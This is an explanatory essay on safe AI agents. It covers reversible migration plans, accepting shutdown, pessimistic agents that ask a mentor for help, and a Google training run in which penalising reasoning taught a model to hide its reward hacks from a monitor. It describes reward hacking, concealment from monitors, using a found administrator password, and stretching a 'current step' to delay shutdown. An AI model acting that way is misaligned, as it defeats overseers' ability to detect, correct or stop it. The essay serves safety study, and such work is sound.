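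Undoing the work means moving 42 batches back, ideally with a script that engineers tested beforehand, since the agent is no longer trustworthy. The script has to handle anything that changed in the meantime, such as a customer registering again after being unable to log in. Moving the records back won't repair any records the agent garbled, so the shop also needs a backup.

Completing the migration from this point would take almost 6 minutes, longer than undoing it. After batch 50, completing it would be faster, just as a robot crossing a road is closer to the far kerb once it passes the middle.

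A person may know things that no script can check, but the shop loses business while it waits for that person to answer. It is therefore sensible to remove the agent's access first, then let the database cancel the open batch, run the tested script if the records are sound, and only then ask someone what to do next.

A better plan would avoid most of the problem by copying every record without deleting any. The old table would stay complete, so the agent could stop at any moment before the website switched over. The engineers would delete the old records only after checking the new ones. This plan requires storage for both tables and a way to copy changes made after copying begins, a reserve like the time a scheduler sets aside for a task that may overrun.

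In September 2025, OpenAI added to its guidelines for models the related principle that agents should prefer reversible actions and should minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In the migration, whether the agent's actions are reversible depends largely on the order of its steps.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, puts human control above finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide Microsoft's model development from 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how models trained under it behave.

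Suppose the migration agent lacks permission to write to the new table after batch 42 and finds an administrator's password in a settings file. Under the draft code, it should report that it has failed instead of using the password. That is the right decision about authority, but it still leaves 420,000 customers unable to log in. The designer therefore also has to limit the harm a failure causes, for instance with the copy-first plan.

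Shutdown raises a similar issue, because an agent allowed to finish its current step before stopping has a reason to describe almost anything as its current step. If a short delay is useful, other software should set and enforce it. A database can cancel an open transaction without the agent's cooperation, so the agent can accept shutdown immediately without leaving the data inconsistent.

### The pessimistic agent

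Asking for help is useful only if the agent does it before making an irreversible mistake. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that asks in time, even about dangers its designers never listed.

The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It gives each model a weight according to how well it fits past experience. It then takes the models in order of weight until their total weight exceeds a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Call this set $M_\beta$. The agent chooses the policy (its rule for acting)

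$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if model $\nu$ is true. In other words, it judges each policy by the worst prediction in the set. It may also defer to a mentor, such as a human, and it tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to do better than its own worst case.

Suppose the agent wants to delete the old customer table, which nobody has done before. In one model, with a weight of 99%, deletion is harmless. Another, with a weight of 1%, makes the same predictions about everything so far but predicts no reward ever again after the deletion. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and may delete the table, but if $\beta$ is 0.995, it considers both and leaves the table alone. If the mentor deletes such a table without harm, that refutes the second model, and the agent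 can do the same later.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, never cause an unprecedented event of the relevant kind. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.

These proofs need strong assumptions. The true world must be among the models the agent considers, and those models must include suitably pessimistic alternatives. The mentor has to be trustworthy, since whatever the mentor does becomes a precedent. The agent also requires far too much computation to run exactly, so the proofs apply to an idealized agent and don't guarantee how any real system will behave. In practice, the mentor would have to answer before the situation got worse, and a queue of other agents' questions could prevent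 that.

### How many questions are enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), examines how rarely an agent can ask and still be safe. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding it through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. To raise that chance to 99%, it needs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step. The acceptable risk per step therefore has to shrink as tasks get longer.

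The first result is that, without further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour, an agent must keep asking the mentor on a fixed share of steps, however long it runs, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the right action follows no pattern that the agent can learn, old answers are of little use in new situations.

The positive result adds two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, the mentor's actions must carry over between similar situations, so that copying in situation $x$ what the mentor did in situation $x'$ adds a risk of at most $L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $L$ is a constant and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations. The proposed algorithm asks for help when it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar enough situation. As the number of steps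 grows, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

If $L$ is 0.01, for example, a precedent at a distance of 0.001 adds a risk of at most 1 in 100,000, which is just low enough for the 1,000-step task.

The hard part for a software agent is measuring similarity. Two database commands can differ by only one word, yet one deletes records and the other just lists the records it would delete. The theorem holds only if the distance measure reflects the danger, and a designer may not know how to build one that does.

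Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) to agents whose actions affect the situations they face afterwards. They prove that such an agent can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent still needs a mentor and a way to apply the mentor's answers to similar states.

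### Experiments on when to ask

Real agents don't have the measures of uncertainty that these theorems assume, so researchers have tested substitutes. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the tests, the coin could be elsewhere.

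Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance. However, when requests were triggered by the agent's internal state, they tended to come too late, after it had made a mistake. Analysis suggested that its network didn't represent the coin at all. An agent that doesn't represent the coin can't be uncertain about where it is, and waiting for more evidence from the same signal wouldn't help.

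Asking works better when the uncertainty shows up in the options. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023), a language model lists possible next steps for a robot. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, both choices could be plausible. The method uses conformal prediction, calibrated on example tasks, to remove unlikely options. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do.

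This lets the designer choose a success rate with a statistical guarantee of reaching it, but the guarantee holds only for new tasks of the same kind as the examples. It also depends on the correct action being on the list, or on the robot recognising that no option fits. An agent that has never encountered the danger of metal in a microwave needs some other reason to ask for help.

### When training acts on the trigger

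A trigger that works well in tests can stop working if developers also use it to train the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that shows how this can happen. The run wasn't part of any production model.

The behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Models often write out their reasoning before answering and may mention the shortcut there, so a monitor can use such mentions as a trigger for switching to a fallback. In this run, however, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

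In the results that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who watched only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned, and no others, would have seen its detection rate drop from 88.8% to 63.6% with no change to the monitor. If the number of hacks grew as much as the associated features did, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the monitor would have missed about 459 of them, up from 112.

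Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading had no access to the written reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

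The same pressure could affect an agent's requests for help. If users give the agent lower ratings whenever it interrupts them, and developers train on those ratings, it may learn to ask less often without getting better at the task. The drop in questions would then look like an improvement in competence.

Training a system on the trigger for its conservative mode isn't always harmful. In the Neural Simplex experiments, penalties for unrecoverable commands made the simulated rover much safer. The decision module calculated the danger from the rover's position and speed, so within the simulation the controller could avoid the penalty only by proposing safer commands. A trigger based on a language model's written reasoning is different, because the model produces that reasoning and could avoid the penalty by changing it instead of its behaviour.

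Developers can reduce the problem by training on checks of the outcome, such as whether the migrated records match the originals, and using the written reasoning only for monitoring. They also need to remeasure the monitor's detection rate after each round of training, using failures confirmed without relying on the monitor.
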